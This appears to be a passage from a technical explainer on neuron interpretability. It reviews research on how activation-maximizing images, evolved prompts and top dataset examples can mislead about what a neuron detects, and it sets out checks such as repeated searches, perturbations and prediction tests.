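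The pictures contained features of the classes the network assigned them to. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier divides all possible pictures among its classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. A search can get deep into that region by combining features that distinguish starfish from other classes, without producing a picture of a whole starfish.

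A second network gave many of the pictures the same label, so their effect didn't depend only on the quirks of the first. The labels matched for 64% of the pictures when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and for about 20% when the networks had different designs. About 0.1% would match by chance.

Unlike activation, however, confidence depends on how far a class's output unit is ahead of the other 999. If the others are all equal, a lead of about 16 gives 99.99% confidence, whether the unit's own activation is high or low. A search that maximizes activation alone has the opposite problem. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture evolved for the hartebeest unit is likely to excite the impala unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Such a picture shows what excites the hartebeest unit but may not show what distinguishes it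 from similar units.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added a class for fooling pictures, trained a new network and ran the search again. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference for networks that classify handwritten digits, but one round cut the median confidence for the ImageNet network from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the encoding.

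Later work mostly changed the search, first by penalizing unnatural images and then by using image generators. These changes make the winning images easier to interpret, but they also mean that a natural appearance is weak evidence about the neuron. A winning image from BigGAN shows a realistic object because nearly every BigGAN image does. The neuron may respond just as strongly to a patch of static that BigGAN cannot generate.

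What a search finds can also depend on the network. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. They evolved a picture that strongly excited a unit, then searched for nearby pictures that silenced it. Across 77 units, activation fell by 111% on average, to below zero. The changes altered what the picture showed instead of just adding noise, so a person could see which content the unit had lost.

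### Top examples from a narrow collection

Real text and photographs avoid unnatural winners, but they can mislead in another way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket or case. Each collection suggested a clear but unrelated explanation of what the neuron responds to.

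To see how general this was, they asked six annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing how its sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and some contained sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
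|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

Across the four collections in the study, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

The most damaging result is that random directions show patterns too, because nobody expects an arbitrary mixture of neurons to represent anything. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents something. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often similar to each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences for the same direction show different patterns in different datasets. The annotators also contributed to the patterns, as the average number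 they reported per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across annotators.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. These consistent trends are a better basis for describing a neuron than its top ten sentences.

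*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) answers this objection by noting that its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. That is a weaker test than ranking the prompts from each part separately. If a neuron responds to song titles in one part and dates in another, a combined list can include prompts from both parts without showing that the neuron responds to different things in each.

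A population search can produce the same illusion even though it does not depend on a collection, because the final prompts of a single run are often closely related. Running the search from different starting points serves the same purpose as using different collections.

### Predicting responses to ordinary pictures

If a winning picture shows what a neuron detects, it should help people predict the response to other pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using feature maps in the image classifier Inception-V1. A feature map is a group of units that apply the same detector at different places in a picture. Participants saw reference pictures for a feature map, either synthetic ones made by gradient ascent or photographs from ImageNet, and then chose which of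 two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Reference pictures | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, 23 participants | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest, 23 participants | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic pictures carry information, but photographs carry more. Participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. If they simply guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer 64% and 84% of the time, respectively. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and feature maps researchers had picked for being easy to interpret gave no significant advantage.

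Photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that synthetic pictures are usually meant to explain how a network handles natural inputs. That is a fair reply if the goal is to learn what a unit does in normal use, but the test doesn't show how well either kind of picture would predict responses to unusual pictures. The test was also easier than most real uses, since one photograph in each pair came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. They tested only one method, which didn't use an image generator, so the figures may not hold for XDream's pictures.

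In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how synthetic pictures made for the output units of Inception-V1 and photographs activate each earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. When compared with real cats, a synthetic cat scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic picture therefore activates the cat unit largely through different processing in the earlier layers, and is weak evidence of how the network recognizes a real cat. Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the synthetic pictures for a unit showed something unrelated to it, while the response to photographs hardly changed.

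They add a mathematical argument. Suppose we know the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and want to predict its activation on every other input. If we always guess the midpoint, the error is never more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee anything better, even if we know the function is a neural network. If a neuron's activation runs from 0 to 10, it could be near 10 for half of all pictures or only for the winner. The maximum is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the winner which function we have.

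The proof covers only the worst case, and real neurons may be much easier to predict than the worst function with the same maximum. Borowski's participants predicted responses from synthetic pictures well above chance, which shows that real neurons often are. But because of the proof, this success must be measured for each kind of neuron rather than assumed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always showing dataset examples alongside.

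Search is useful because it can find activating inputs that a dataset lacks. In text, EPO found misspellings that activate the "example" neuron, and for one latent in *ContextBench*, it corrected a description that dataset examples had suggested. Neither finding conflicts with Borowski's results, because search is better for discovering what else could activate a neuron even though dataset examples are better evidence of what it usually does. A rare trigger found by search is misleading only if someone presents it as the neuron's usual trigger.

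### Many inputs with nearly the same activation

A winning input can look natural and be easy to understand without showing most of what the neuron does. In visual cortex, simple cells respond to stripes at a certain angle and position, while complex cells respond to stripes at a certain angle wherever the light and dark bars fall. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated a complex cell that gave at least 80% of its maximum response for every position of the bars but responded slightly more to one position than to the others. Four of six searches from random starts ended at that position. A simple cell would yield the same kind of picture, so the winning input doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to the bars in other positions.

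Their remedy is to search for a whole set of pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that excite the neuron but differ from one another, by maximizing

$$\sum_i f(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\ne j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

where $P$ measures how natural a picture is and $d$ is the distance between two pictures in the layer before the neuron. The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how much naturalness and variety count.

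The last term uses the smallest distance because an average can be high without much variety. If the positions of the bars are points on a circle, six pictures spread evenly around it are 108° apart on average, and so are six pictures split evenly between two opposite points. The smallest distance is 60° in the first case and 0° in the second.

Cadena and colleagues raise $\lambda$ until the average activation is about to fall below a chosen level, which was 90% of the maximum for units in the image classifier VGG-19. In one of its early layers, this at least doubled the smallest distance between pictures for every unit and increased it a hundredfold for some. Units in the same network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the network must have learned this tolerance. Some units responded to a texture in any position, while others responded to a shape only in a particular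 place but in many colours and sizes.

Cadena and colleagues used gradients, but a population search could use the formula as its score if each candidate were a set of pictures. Fitness sharing and crowding have a similar aim but keep the usual one picture per candidate.

Tausani and colleagues built a search that needs no gradients and goes straight for the differences. Their program, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with a strong picture $x^*$ found by XDream and looks for a picture $x$ with two properties:

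- the distance $\|a(x)-a(x^*)\|$ should be as large as possible, where $a$ lists the pixels or the activations in a chosen layer;
- the difference in the target's activation, $|f(x)-f(x^*)|$, should be as small as possible.

CMA-ES proposes DeePSiM codes from random starts. It needs only a ranking of the pictures, so the program can combine the two goals by ranking the pictures on the Pareto frontier first, then those on the frontier of the remaining pictures, and so on.

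When the distance was measured in pixels, the activations of 77 units fell by an average of 34%. They may still have been very high. If the goldfish unit lost 34% of the 72.42 that XDream reached, its activation would be about 48, still above that for the best ImageNet photograph. But a picture that produces two-thirds of the maximum activation is weaker evidence of what a neuron ignores than one that produces 90%.

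The answer also depends on how difference is measured. Distance in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, distance in a middle layer changed texture, and distance in a late layer changed the object's pose. Tausani and colleagues had 25 people and several other networks identify the object in such pictures from 12 options. For an ordinary network, the pictures became easier to recognize when distance was measured in a deeper layer. For the network trained to resist misleading changes, they became harder to recognize, which reduced its initial advantage. So a network whose winning pictures look sensible to people may still treat things as equivalent when people would not.

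In a brain, measuring distance in an earlier area rather than in pixels requires extra recordings from that area. Tausani and colleagues report that the method still works with recordings from only a small fraction of the area's units.

### Checking a winner

The easiest check is to repeat the search from different starting points. If each run has a one in ten chance of ending at a second kind of trigger, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it and 30 runs have a 4% chance. Agreement between runs is evidence that the search found the maximum, but it doesn't show what else the neuron responds to, as the complex cell illustrates. XDream's runs instead produced different pictures with similar scores, and blending the winners helped show how they were related. A few runs that reward differences from earlier winners are often more useful than the same number of plain repeats.

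The next step is to vary the winning input and measure how the neuron's response changes. Wang and Ponce did this after BigGAN searches, along 10 to 20 directions in code space. Where a search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope. After weak searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A slope suggests that the search stopped before reaching the peak response. Bell-shaped curves show which changes the neuron is sensitive to, and flat ones show which changes have no effect. For a prompt, the equivalent is to replace one token at a time.

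Comparisons between winning inputs and dataset examples should hold naturalness equal. For text, evolved prompts and dataset passages should meet the same cross-entropy limits, and both methods should get the same computing time. Images have no equally simple measure of naturalness, but one can redraw the best photographs with the search's own generator and measure the neuron's response again. If the redrawn photographs excite the neuron as much as the winner does, the winner's advantage over the originals came from the generator's style. This test suits DeePSiM, which reproduces photographs fairly faithfully, but not BigGAN, which tends to change the object they show.

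The most demanding check is to predict responses to new inputs. The experimenter writes down a description, such as "a curved brown edge", before seeing any further responses. Someone else then collects inputs that fit it and near misses that do not, such as straight brown edges and curved green ones. The set should include inputs with middling activations, because telling the strongest from the weakest is easy. If the test is to choose between two inputs in each of 20 pairs, guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Showing that one method's winners are more informative than another's takes many more pairs, about 180 per method to detect a difference as large as 82% against 92% in four out of five experiments.

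For language models, the same test should include a few random directions, described from their top examples in the same way. If those descriptions predict activations on new inputs as well as the neuron's description does, the neuron is no more meaningful than a random direction.
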